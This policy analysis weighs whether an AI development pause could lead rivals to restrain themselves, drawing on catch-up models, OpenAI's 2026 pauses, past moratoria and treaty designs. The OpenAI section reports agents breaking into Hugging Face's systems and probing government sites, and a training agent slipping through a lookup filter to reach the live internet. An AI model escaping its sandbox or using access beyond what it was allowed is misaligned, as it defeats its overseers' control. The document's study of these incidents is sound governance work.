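How much a follower can learn from the leader depends on the kind of restraint. If the leader's companies pause training but keep serving customers, a follower can keep distilling their existing models until it nearly matches them. If the leader delays a release but keeps training, the follower has less to copy and the lead may grow. Theft can make such a delay pointless, because unreleased models can be stolen too. It could also suddenly erase much of a lead, so estimates of how long a country can safely pause assume that nobody steals its best model during the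 pause.

### How long a lead lasts

AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. If the lead is six months, Chinese developers would take twelve months to make progress that took American developers six. They had kept pace before the halt, so their speed would fall by half because they would no longer have an advancing leader to learn from.

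The same one-year estimate means that China would move at a third of the former American speed if the lead were four months, and at two-thirds if it were eight.

Half speed is an average. A follower would probably move fast at first, while it still had much to copy, and slow down as it drew closer. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, describes this by splitting the follower's progress into its own research and learning from the leader, which shrinks in proportion to the gap. If *u* is the ratio of learning to own research when the leader halts, and δ is the share of the gap that learning closes each month, the follower catches up after

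ln(1 + *u*) / δ months.

If the leader halts with a six-month lead and the follower takes twelve months to catch up, *u* is about 3.9 and δ about 0.13. At the moment of the halt, learning from the leader supplies about 80% of the follower's progress. The follower starts at the leader's old speed and slows to about a fifth of it by the time it catches up.

This matters to a country that wants to pause for a few months and then resume. The table shows how much of a six-month lead would remain under three assumptions.

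| Length of the halt | Follower keeps its old speed | Follower moves at half speed | Follower slows as it gets closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 4.5 months | 3.5 months |
| 6 months | None | 3 months | 1.9 months |
| 9 months | 3 months behind | 1.5 months | 0.7 months |
| 12 months | 6 months behind | None | None |

If the follower slows as it gets closer, a six-month halt uses up more than two-thirds of the lead, even though the leader could halt for twice as long before losing its lead entirely. The leader would still be in front after six months, but with little room for another pause.

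The answer also depends on the size of the lead, which nobody knows exactly. A country that halts for nine months loses a four-month lead if its rival averages more than 44% of the leader's pre-halt speed during that time. The threshold is 67% for a six-month lead and 89% for an eight-month lead.

AI Futures Project's lowest estimate of the lead, four months, is hard to reconcile with its estimate that China would take a year to close it. By Gan's equations, both can be true only if 94% of Chinese progress comes from learning from the leader. That looks too high, given how much original research Chinese developers publish. If the lead is only four months, China would probably catch up in well under a year. The follower's supply of chips also affects how quickly it catches up. In a version of the model where research speeds up over time, a follower six months behind but with as much computing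 power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months.

Slowing down is less risky than stopping. If American developers worked at half speed while China kept its full speed, they would lose a six-month lead in a year. But if the follower depends on learning from the leader as much as Gan's equations imply, China would slow too. About three months of the lead would remain after a year, and it would level off at a little over two months. The follower overtakes only if the leader moves more slowly than the follower could on its own.

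Gan took the one-year estimate from AI Futures Project, so these calculations do not confirm it, but they show how much depends on it. A better estimate would need evidence of how fast Chinese developers progress when they have no stronger American model to copy.

Keeping the lead and reducing the total danger are different aims. Gan simulates the period between AI that automates coding and AI that surpasses scientists in every field, and assumes that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. If both countries race, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80%. A twelve-month halt by the leader alone cuts it to 29%, compared with 27% for a joint halt of the same length. But this assumes that the danger ends everywhere as soon as one country finishes safely. If the follower's project stays dangerous until it finishes too, even a two-year joint halt leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe.

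In these simulations, two of AI Futures Project's own proposals, a monthly ceiling on risk and a rule that only older models may do AI research, make the leader safer but raise the global risk if the follower keeps racing. They slow the leader most when its models are already very capable, which lets a less careful follower catch up at a dangerous stage. Fixed shares of computing power avoid this by spreading the delay more evenly. This result assumes that the follower is less careful, which is a reason to find out how Chinese developers handle safety before choosing a rule.

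### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI halted some training in July 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. It announced a further slowdown on August 18. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the break-in and to early evidence that the company's coming model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level for hacking ability in its safety framework.

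For two weeks OpenAI stopped *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results, on the newest models it planned to release. It used the time to secure its research systems and test them against attack. Some of this training had resumed by the time of the announcement, but the largest planned run was still on hold. Many other jobs had to wait until OpenAI moved them to better-protected systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that new monitoring software added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered, and that OpenAI said it would not pass this on to customers.

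Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor, did not follow its lead. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. Both companies were delaying some releases or giving selected partners access first, but neither had stopped developing new models.

The next halt followed an incident on September 20. An agent was training on a search task with a stored copy of the web and was not supposed to have access to the live internet. It found a gap in the filter that controls which addresses a program can look up, and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's report, which says the company stopped this run and later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools.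 The wider pause ended on October 1.

No other leading company is known to have paused in response, and the US government did not treat the halt as a model for others. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that President Trump ruled out "putting on brakes" because the United States was far ahead of China. That same week, he agreed with Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers. On September 29, with OpenAI's training still halted, six companies signed the White House accord. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and no limit on speed.

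These episodes are weak evidence of what a national slowdown would do. OpenAI stopped to repair its own systems and did not ask anyone to join it. Two weeks is also too short for a competitor to change its research plans. Altman had said in August that the pause would affect only later releases, and OpenAI still unveiled GPT-6 Astra in early September. The episodes do show that a company can halt its most advanced training for a week or two without an agreement, even while its revenue trails a competitor's, but they provide no evidence that others would join without being asked.

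### Reactions in China

Chinese business media treated the August pause with suspicion. The financial newswire Cailian Press, in *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026), called it the latest fashion in American AI circles for showing off a model's power. It also noted that OpenAI had already announced restrictions on Astra work on August 7, so the two-week pause was largely over before most people heard of it.

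*“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), an article for the business news outlet Yicai, describes similar doubts among internet users. Some asked how anyone outside OpenAI could check that it had made its systems safer. Others suspected the pause was marketing, or wondered whether companies would start to cite safety whenever a training run went badly. Liu reported that OpenAI's investors were disappointed with its growth, with second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion compared with more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic. She questioned whether a frontier company whose competitors were speeding up would delay training for a risk it had not fully measured.

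An American pause will not persuade people in China to slow down if they see it as advertising or as cover for a failed project. A Chinese official with these doubts would want evidence from inside the company, but OpenAI offered only a technical report some weeks later.

After the July employee statement, Hajdari wrote that the Chinese government had also shown no sign of wanting to slow down, and that Xi had just urged countries to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI. Industry observers told her that many Chinese laboratories lack the computing power for extensive safety training and have concentrated on raw capability. A pause would burden such a laboratory differently from OpenAI, since the laboratory could not easily use the time for large safety experiments.

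Some Chinese conduct in these months looked like restraint, such as Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3, but no evidence connects it with the American calls to slow down. Z.ai may have been copying the release practice Anthropic used in April or reacting to the same danger.

### How to recognise a response

Benchmark scores could easily mislead a government that has slowed down about what its rival is doing. If the United States halted and Chinese progress fell to half its former speed, American officials might think China had matched their restraint, even if its developers were working as hard as ever and had only run out of American advances to copy. To tell the difference, officials would have to look at the inputs to Chinese development as well as the results.

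| | Rival matches the slowdown | Rival ignores it | Rival exploits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | Falls below earlier plans | Grows as planned | Grows faster, perhaps at customers' expense |
| Capability of new models | Slows more than the loss of a leader explains | Slows about as much as that loss explains | Slows less, or speeds up |
| Copying and theft | No increase | Continues as before | More attempts on the leader's models |
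| Access for outsiders | Inspectors can see training records | No change | Less access, more secrecy |

A single sign that a rival had also slowed would prove little. Chinese developers might train less because they cannot get chips, and a company might withhold a model for commercial reasons. The best evidence would be a cut that outsiders could check, that began after the other country slowed, and that the rival made despite having enough chips to continue. Wagman suggests watching for unusual growth in computing power and a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does on its own, as warning signs that would trigger an agreed slowdown. These signs would also help expose a country that was using a rival's pause to get ahead.

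A country that slows down may not see how its rivals respond until months later. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models AI competition, assumes that a company's internal progress becomes visible to others only after a delay, when the company deploys the result. If that delay is four months, a country that halts for three months will have to decide whether to extend the halt when it can see only models its rival built before the halt began.

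## What earlier national moratoria led to

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were too short to show how a rival responds over several years. Governments have held back other technologies for much longer without an agreement, and historians know what other countries did next. In four of the six cases below, a treaty followed within two to ten years. But people remember such cases partly because a treaty followed, so these six are a poor guide to how often national restraint leads to one.

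### Biological weapons, 1969

President Richard Nixon announced on November 25, 1969 that the United States would never use biological weapons, would destroy its stocks and do only defensive research. A six-month review by every relevant agency had found that the weapons gave the country no compelling military advantage, and it could already deter an attack with nuclear weapons. The State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, which carried out the decision, still allowed the armed forces to keep chemical weapons abroad and to go on using herbicides and tear gas, as they were doing in Vietnam.

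Nixon had several motives. A State Department history describes the announcement as a way to help win Senate approval for the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, suggests a less open motive. Secret field trials had shown that germ weapons could kill on a huge scale, and American planners feared that poorer countries would build them as a cheap answer to the US nuclear arsenal. By giving up germ weapons, Nixon could misleadingly imply that they were not worth having.

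Britain had proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968, before Nixon's decision, which did much to advance the negotiations. The Soviet Union dropped its demand to negotiate on chemical and biological weapons together, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. Like Nixon's policy, the convention bans developing, producing or stockpiling the weapons but allows work with germs for protective and other peaceful purposes. It has no inspections. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

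The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin did not admit the real cause until 1992. Ken Alibek, a former director of the programme, wrote in a 1999 memoir that he and his colleagues never believed Nixon's announcement. The American decision helped produce a treaty but did not restrain the main rival. The United States lost little only because it had already concluded that it could do without the weapons.

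### CFCs in spray cans, 1978

In 1974 two chemists proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans, refrigerators and foams, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how American companies acted before the federal government. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, other consumer brands followed, and Oregon passed a ban. According to *Sweden Bans CFCs in Aerosols (1978)* (Today in Conservation, 2018), Sweden became the first country to ban CFCs in sprays, in January 1978. Two months later, US agencies banned CFCs as spray propellants but did not restrict other uses.

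Canada and Norway adopted similar bans, but the governments of the large European producers rejected the American approach. Maxwell and Briscoe cite an estimate that US manufacturers lost 20% of the world market because of the US ban. The ban also didn't hold down production for long, because by the mid-1980s growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foams had more than made up for the fall in spray cans.

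At first, the national measures made a treaty harder to reach. The United States and its allies proposed an aerosol ban like their own, while the European Community proposed a cap on production capacity like the one it already had. Each side wanted a rule that would require it to change almost nothing, and in 1985 they agreed only to cooperate on research and keep talking.

That spring British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Public alarm revived, and American companies expected strict new rules at home. DuPont, which had nearly a quarter of the world's CFC capacity, had identified substitutes in the 1970s but stopped funding the research because customers would not buy substitutes that cost 5 to 10 times as much. A worldwide limit would create a market for them, and only a few large companies could make them. In September 1986 DuPont announced its support for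 international limits, which it preferred to tougher American rules. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) likewise finds that the industry first opposed binding rules, then supported them and competed to sell the alternatives.

The resulting Montreal Protocol of September 1987 covered all uses of certain CFCs, not only aerosols. Its members committed to cutting production and imports of these CFCs to half their 1986 level by 1998, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). In 1990 they agreed to end production by 2000 and set up a fund to help developing countries switch. Members report their production and trade every year and restrict trade in CFCs with non-members. Scientists can also measure the gases in the air, and in 2018 they reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC. They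 later traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities cracked down.

The American ban contributed to this result mainly by giving US companies a reason to want the same rules for everyone. That might not have been enough without the ozone hole, since the ban had not persuaded the Europeans in its first seven years.

### The first nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

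The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, and people around the world feared the fallout. At the end of March 1958, the Soviet government announced that it was unilaterally stopping its tests. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified documents, reports that this put Washington under great political pressure. President Eisenhower first arranged a conference of scientists from both sides on how to detect tests. On August 22, the day after the scientists finished their report, he offered to stop testing for a year if the other two countries did the same. All three hurried through more tests in September and October, then stopped.

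The halt lasted almost three years, while diplomats in Geneva tried to make it permanent. They disagreed mostly about inspections. The scientists had proposed 170 monitoring posts, but instruments alone could not always distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake. In early 1959 the Americans announced that the problem was worse than the scientists had thought. They were wrong, because the US Air Force had overestimated how often small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union. The work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for years.

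At first the Americans wanted about 20 inspections a year and the Soviets would accept three. By early 1963 Kennedy was willing to consider five or six, but Khrushchev would not go above three. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". A country that is behind may therefore refuse inspections even if it isn't cheating.

By then the moratorium was over. Both governments' armed forces had been pressing them to resume testing, and the Soviet Union did so on September 1, 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. According to Cortright (2025), in *How the United States achieved its de facto nuclear test ban*, it set off 59 explosions that year, nearly all within three months. A series of that size takes long preparation, so the Soviet military had probably begun preparing during the moratorium. The United States resumed underground testing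 two weeks later, and together the two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

The treaty of August 1963 covered only the part of the moratorium that each side could check with its own instruments, banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground tests remained legal, so nobody had to agree on inspections. Fallout from the superpowers' tests ended, but Burr and Montford argue that the treaty helped the superpowers develop weapons by making underground testing routine. France and China never signed. France had tested its first bomb during the moratorium, in February 1960, and China followed in 1964. Together they later held dozens of atmospheric tests.

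### Gorbachev's moratorium, 1985 to 1987

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on August 6, 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ins and outs of Gorbachev's nuclear test ban* describes how he promised in early 1986 to continue until the next American test, but extended the halt again even after that test took place in April. The Reagan administration refused to join, saying that a ban would be difficult to verify and that it needed tests to make sure its weapons worked, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*.

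Gorbachev's government answered the first objection by letting American scientists set up earthquake sensors less than 200 kilometres from its main test site in Kazakhstan, which no Soviet leader had offered before. The scientists were taking measurements by July 1986. On August 8 Representative Ed Markey showed one of their first recordings to the House, which voted 234 to 155 to stop paying for American tests above one kiloton if the Soviet halt continued. The Senate did not agree. Von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues (2025), in *An appreciation*, credit the Soviet openness with reviving support in Congress for a test ban. Two of them organised the project and so have a stake in its success, but the timing of the vote supports their account.

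In December 1986, five senior Soviet officials reviewed their country's moratorium on nuclear testing in a secret memo, published by the Wilson Center as *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilateral Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986). They counted 23 American tests since the moratorium began and warned that extending it might harm Soviet security. To keep the political gains they thought it had brought, they proposed resuming tests only after the first American test of 1987, and at about the previous rate. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. By September it had carried out 16 tests, and the two governments had agreed to begin full negotiations on testing by December, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stage 16th Underground Nuclear Test Since Moratorium*.

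### The American moratorium of 1992

Soviet nuclear testing soon ran into opposition at home. After gas escaped from an underground test in Kazakhstan in February 1989, protesters forced the government to close the site there. The Soviet Union carried out its last test, in the Arctic, in October 1990. A year later Gorbachev announced another moratorium, and Yeltsin continued it and asked the Americans to stop testing too.

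This time Congress acted, passing a law in October 1992 that stopped American tests for nine months, then allowed up to 15 more tests for specific safety and reliability problems, and required all testing to end by September 30, 1996 if other countries had stopped by then. President George H. W. Bush opposed it, but its sponsors had attached it to a spending bill with money for his home state of Texas, and the Senate had passed it 68 to 26. Cortright gives most of the credit to years of protest and lobbying. Von Hippel (2019), in *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing*, puts more weight on the Russian halt. The law's wording supports him, since it made a permanent end depend on whether other countries stopped.

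The nuclear weapons laboratories wanted all 15 tests. Hazel O'Leary, President Clinton's energy secretary, questioned whether the tests were necessary. Von Hippel remembers one laboratory director telling O'Leary at a 1993 meeting, in effect, that the laboratories could agree if they received as much money for not testing as for testing. The laboratories got a programme of lasers, supercomputers and small experiments, and the White House enforced a minimum weapons budget of $3.6 billion a year. Clinton extended the moratorium in July 1993 without approving any tests.

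He also warned that he would prepare to resume testing if another country broke the moratorium. China tested on October 5, 1993, and seven more times by July 1996. France carried out six tests in 1995 and 1996. The United States did not resume testing, because American officials wanted other countries to extend the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1995 and to agree on a test ban. Its restraint did not persuade China or France to stop immediately, and both finished the tests they wanted before signing the ban.

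The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature on September 24, 1996, six days before the deadline in the American law. The negotiating conference had failed to reach the consensus it needed, as IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. Congress had set a complete halt to testing as its goal, and the treaty extended that halt to every country. The US Senate nevertheless rejected the treaty in 1999. Opponents expected the United States to comply while other countries cheated.

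Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force. It has 188 signatures, but nine states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it, among them the United States and China (Arms Control Association, *The CTBT at 30*, 2026). Russia has withdrawn its ratification. A worldwide network of 321 monitoring stations is already operating, but inspectors cannot visit a suspicious site until the treaty takes effect. Inspections matter because the remaining dispute is about very small explosions that the network might miss. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) quotes official American assessments that Russia has carried out experiments with a nuclear yield, while the United States has forgone them. Russia and China deny testing. Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, reports that the United States and Russia both threatened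 in late 2025 to resume testing. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested since 1996.

### Human cloning

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. She was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. Dozens of governments responded by banning human cloning, for ethical reasons and because the method was so unsafe.

France and Germany proposed a UN treaty in 2001 that would ban cloning to produce a child. Hardly any government defended such cloning, but the United States, Costa Rica and others insisted that the treaty also ban cloning embryos for medical research, which Britain and several other countries permitted. Neither side would compromise on its domestic policy. In 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. Some European countries have a binding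 agreement among themselves, but there is no worldwide treaty, and no international body checks what laboratories do.

Even so, nobody is known to have cloned a person. National laws have so far been enough to prevent it, because few people wanted human cloning and no government expected a rival to gain power from it.

### What frontier AI has in common with these cases

| Case | Cheap substitute | Visible violations | Military value | Domestic industry that gains from common rules |
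|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Nuclear deterrence, which the US already had | No | Low in American eyes, high in Soviet eyes | None |
| CFCs in sprays, 1978 | Yes for sprays; dearer for other uses | Yes, through production data and air samples | None | Large chemical companies |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | Underground tests, at higher cost | Yes above ground; uncertain below | High | None |
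| Nuclear tests, 1985 | None | Yes, except small tests | High | None |
| Nuclear tests, 1992 | Simulation and experiments, at high cost | Yes, except very small tests | High | Weapons laboratories, once the government paid them |
| Human cloning | Ordinary fertility treatment for most patients | Hard to see before a birth | None | None |
| Frontier AI | Existing models, for some uses | Large data centres, but not what they are computing | High | Possibly the leading developers |

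AI most resembles nuclear testing, because governments expect military power from it. Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons is a weaker comparison, because his advisers considered those weapons nearly useless, whereas the US military now runs frontier models on its classified networks. The test bans show that governments will sometimes limit a technology they value. But by 1992 the United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests and China fewer than 40, and American designers had little left to learn from another explosion. AI developers still gain a great deal from each new model, so the leader would give up more by stopping than the United States did.

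Governments might take the 1963 treaty as a reason to start with what they can already check, such as the largest training runs. But developers might respond as the weapons designers did, by moving to work the rules do not cover. A limit on large runs could shift money and staff to better algorithms and smaller experiments, which are harder to detect.

The leading AI companies have some of DuPont's motives. They face more and more rules at home, and common rules would bind their competitors too. They might also gain if strict requirements kept out cheaper rivals, as critics of Anthropic suspect. But DuPont could sell a replacement that did the same job as the banned product at a higher price. AI companies can keep selling their current models, but they have no safer product that does what a more capable model would do. The harm from CFCs was also easier to demonstrate. Within months of the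 Montreal Protocol, measurements had tied CFCs to the ozone hole, while experts still disagree widely about the danger from AI.

Cloning is the only case in which national bans have worked without a worldwide treaty, and it is also the case least like AI. Few people wanted cloning, whereas more than a billion people use AI and investors expect large profits from the next models.

An AI halt might also have less time to produce a treaty than earlier moratoria had. Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing lasted more than 18 months, and the 23 tests the United States carried out in that time barely changed the military balance. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up with the United States in AI. By that estimate, China would catch up before an American halt as long as Gorbachev's ended. In the four cases that ended in a treaty, the shortest time from announcement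 to signing was Nixon's, at more than two years. A government that wanted an AI treaty before its rivals caught up would have to negotiate at least twice as fast, or slow its developers without stopping them.

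## Whether national rules can become parts of an agreement

Negotiators with only months to reach an agreement could save time by building on rules that countries already have. A limit on frontier AI would need at least six parts: a definition of the models it covers, a register of developers, inspection, incident reports, a power to stop a training run, and penalties. Existing laws supply rough versions of all of these except the power to stop a training run. No law in the United States, China or the EU expressly lets officials stop one on the grounds that the resulting model would be too capable.

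| Part | Closest national rules | What an agreement would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of covered models | Compute thresholds in the EU and three US states; compute, size and ranking tests in China's draft export list | A common test and a way to update it |
| Register of developers | EU notification; New York's disclosure statement; China's filing and export registration | Records of chips, data centres and unreleased models |
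| Inspection | Illinois's yearly audit; evaluations by the EU's AI Office; Chinese checks on public services | Inspectors whom other governments trust |
| Incident reports | The three state laws; the EU's AI Act | Reports of near misses, and a duty to tell other governments |
| Power to stop a training run | None; the EU can take a model off its market | The power itself, in every country with frontier developers |
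| Penalties | EU fines of up to 3% of turnover; suspension of a service in China | Consequences for a government that breaks the agreement |

China and the United States would both need new legislation to fill the gap on training. China's legislature put AI on its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no official draft of a general AI law, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. China's industry ministry and nine other agencies did issue trial measures on the ethical review of AI in April 2026, and these cover research. Institutions are mainly responsible for reviewing their own research under the measures, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. Their review committees could record a planned training run's compute before it starts, but a company's committee is unlikely to stop its most important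 project.

Incident reports would be easier to share, provided governments agree on what counts as an incident. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without triggering California's duty to report. In September, 26 attorneys general asked Congress for a government-led response to such incidents, with public findings. They wrote that Anthropic and Meta had also acknowledged dangerous and unlawful actions by their agents on the open web (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans*, 2026). An international definition would have to include escapes that injure nobody, because these give other countries the earliest warning.

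### One model under different thresholds

Suppose a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model with 2 trillion parameters, of which 100 billion are active at a time, and trains it on 20 trillion tokens (the word fragments that a model reads). The usual formula puts its training compute at

6 × (10^11 active parameters) × (2 × 10^13 tokens) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

This is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but only about an eighth of the 10^26 that the American states and China's draft use. The model has exactly enough parameters to meet China's size test. European officials would therefore treat it as a frontier model because of its compute, and Chinese officials would do so because of its size, but American state officials would not. Small changes to the design would change which officials treat it as one.

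| Model | Training compute | EU | US states | China's draft list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion parameters, 100 billion active, 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^25 | Covered | Not covered | Covered by size |
| The same model with 15 trillion tokens | 9 × 10^24 | Not covered, unless designated | Not covered | Covered by size |
| 1.9 trillion parameters, 100 billion active, 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^25 | Covered | Not covered | Covered only if it ranks in the world's top ten |
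| 1.9 trillion parameters, 500 billion active, 40 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^26 | Covered | Covered | Covered by compute |

A developer can avoid the size test by removing 5% of the parameters, which would probably barely affect what the model can do. Compute is harder to reduce without losing capability, but an agreement would have to specify which stages of training count. California counts reinforcement learning, so the first model in the table would come under its law if the developer used another 8.8 × 10^25 operations on that stage, more than seven times the compute used in the original training.

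Governments could agree to cover every model that meets any member's test. No country would have to give up its own definition, but inspectors would have more models to check. A single compute threshold of 10^25 operations would be simpler but would miss the second model in the table. That is acceptable because total size is a weak guide to capability when most parameters are inactive.

China's draft also has performance tests for agents, which come closer to measuring what a capability limit would restrict. According to Rong, one test covers systems that coordinate at least 60 agents at once, with 85% consistency and in no more than twice the time a single agent needs. Another covers agents that can use at least 200 outside tools and choose the right one 90% of the time. Results on such tests depend on the tasks the examiners set, and a developer can learn the results only after building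 the system.

Members would also have to keep lowering any compute threshold as algorithms improve. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose that experts lower the threshold whenever a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than earlier models needed. The European Commission can already change the EU's threshold without a new law. An agreement that required every member to ratify each change would soon be out of date, so governments would have to let a panel that includes people from rival countries change the threshold.

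### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes leaving the supervision of companies to national regulators. A new International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify whole jurisdictions. It would check, for example, whether the United States had adequate rules for frontier developers and enforced them, but it would not inspect each developer itself.

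This design comes from aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering efforts. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well states oversee their airlines. If a country's oversight is poor, other countries can restrict flights by its airlines, so even careful airlines there have a reason to want a better regulator.

For AI, certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell advanced chips to those countries. After a transition period, a country would need such trade rules to be certified. Countries normally have to coordinate to punish a violator, and each would prefer that the others bear the cost. Under this scheme, each member's domestic law would impose the punishment automatically, and countries would have to coordinate to avoid punishing the violator.

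Much existing regulation could fit into this design. The EU's AI Office and a future American regulator could each regulate their own companies. This would also protect trade secrets, because foreign officials would review the regulators' work more than the companies' code. Countries without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them. Trager and colleagues thought a small group of countries might have to start, and that countries could agree on the structure within six months of a summit.

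The trade penalty would work best against countries that matter least for frontier AI. A small state could not do without access to certified markets, but the United States and China are such large markets that other members would hesitate to exclude either. Customs officers would also struggle to tell whether an engineer had used an uncertified model to design part of a car.

A more serious gap is that the scheme covers only civilian AI, exempting systems built under direct state authority for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence. Trager and colleagues expected military agreements to take longer and hoped that civilian rules would be practice for them. Until military agreements exist, a government could move a forbidden training run into a defence programme. This gap was reasonable in 2023, when private companies did nearly all frontier development for civilian customers,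 but it is harder to accept now that the Pentagon has agreements to run the same companies' models on classified networks.

### Belfield's sequence from domestic rules to chips

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, also starts with national regulators, but he makes access to chips the main reward for joining. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes four institutions, beginning with domestic rules that become stricter in stages:

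- Developers notify the government before a frontier training run. Later they submit a risk assessment, and eventually they need approval to begin.
- They report how they protect their models from theft, then have to meet fixed security standards.
- Data centres report large training jobs, then admit auditors and inspectors.
- Developers share their safety tests. Independent bodies then repeat the tests, and regulators decide whether to allow release.

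In each case, a duty to report becomes a requirement to get permission. The weak transparency laws of 2025 and 2026 could therefore be early steps towards the missing power to regulate training. A permission requirement would affect only five to ten large companies, each of which might carry out one or two frontier training runs a year.

The second institution, the agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would grow out of the network of national AI safety institutes. The institutes would first test models together. Governments would then agree on safeguards at summits, and the agency would monitor compliance and try out inspections of data centres.

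The third proposal is a Secure Chips Agreement, the counterpart of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Each advanced chip would have a unique identity in a register, and auditors would randomly check who held it. Eventually, countries could import these chips only if the agency had certified their domestic rules. Belfield argues that this is easier than controlling nuclear supplies because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each type of good that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

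The fourth institution, a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models, is a poor basis for restraint with China. It would reach agreements with adversaries only in its last phase, after the allies had pooled their resources. Beijing would probably see it as an attempt to win the AI race. The other three institutions do not depend on it.

The offer of chips would work with China only if American officials were willing to let it buy the best ones, which would reverse their policy since 2022. The offer is also worth less each year as China builds its own supply. Belfield expected the whole sequence to take years or decades. The American rule he started from, Biden's order on reporting large training runs, has since been revoked.

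### A shared power to halt

Some proposed agreements go beyond certificates and give each government a direct way to stop the others. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a version in which the members jointly hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so any member could halt AI development by withholding its key.

One technical basis for this is *offline licensing*, a tool that Al Ramiah and colleagues list. A chip works only while it has a valid licence, which expires after a set time or amount of computing. A national regulator could use this to enforce a domestic limit. If each licence also needed the other government's signature, the domestic system would become an international one.

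Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to accept shared keys to AI chips soon. The same chips serve hospitals, banks and armed forces, so a government could use its key as a weapon in a dispute unrelated to AI safety. Chips already in use would also need new hardware or secure software. Finke mentions shared keys as the more favourable case, then assumes that governments will not have them. Without them, members would comply mainly to protect their reputations, which is a much weaker safeguard.

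### How an agreement ends

A government will be reluctant to join an agreement if it cannot see a way out. Finke considers an agreement between NATO's members and China to cap training compute, and asks when they should raise the cap. He surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and ozone, and found none with specific criteria for ending all its restrictions. Most instead set out how a dissatisfied member can leave.

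A fixed end date is easy to verify, but companies could spend the wait preparing for a surge. Governments could instead raise the cap after a period without serious AI incidents. However, a quiet period under restrictions is weak evidence of what would happen without them, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident on purpose. A council of experts might judge the danger more accurately, but governments would not want to be bound by judgements they disagreed with.

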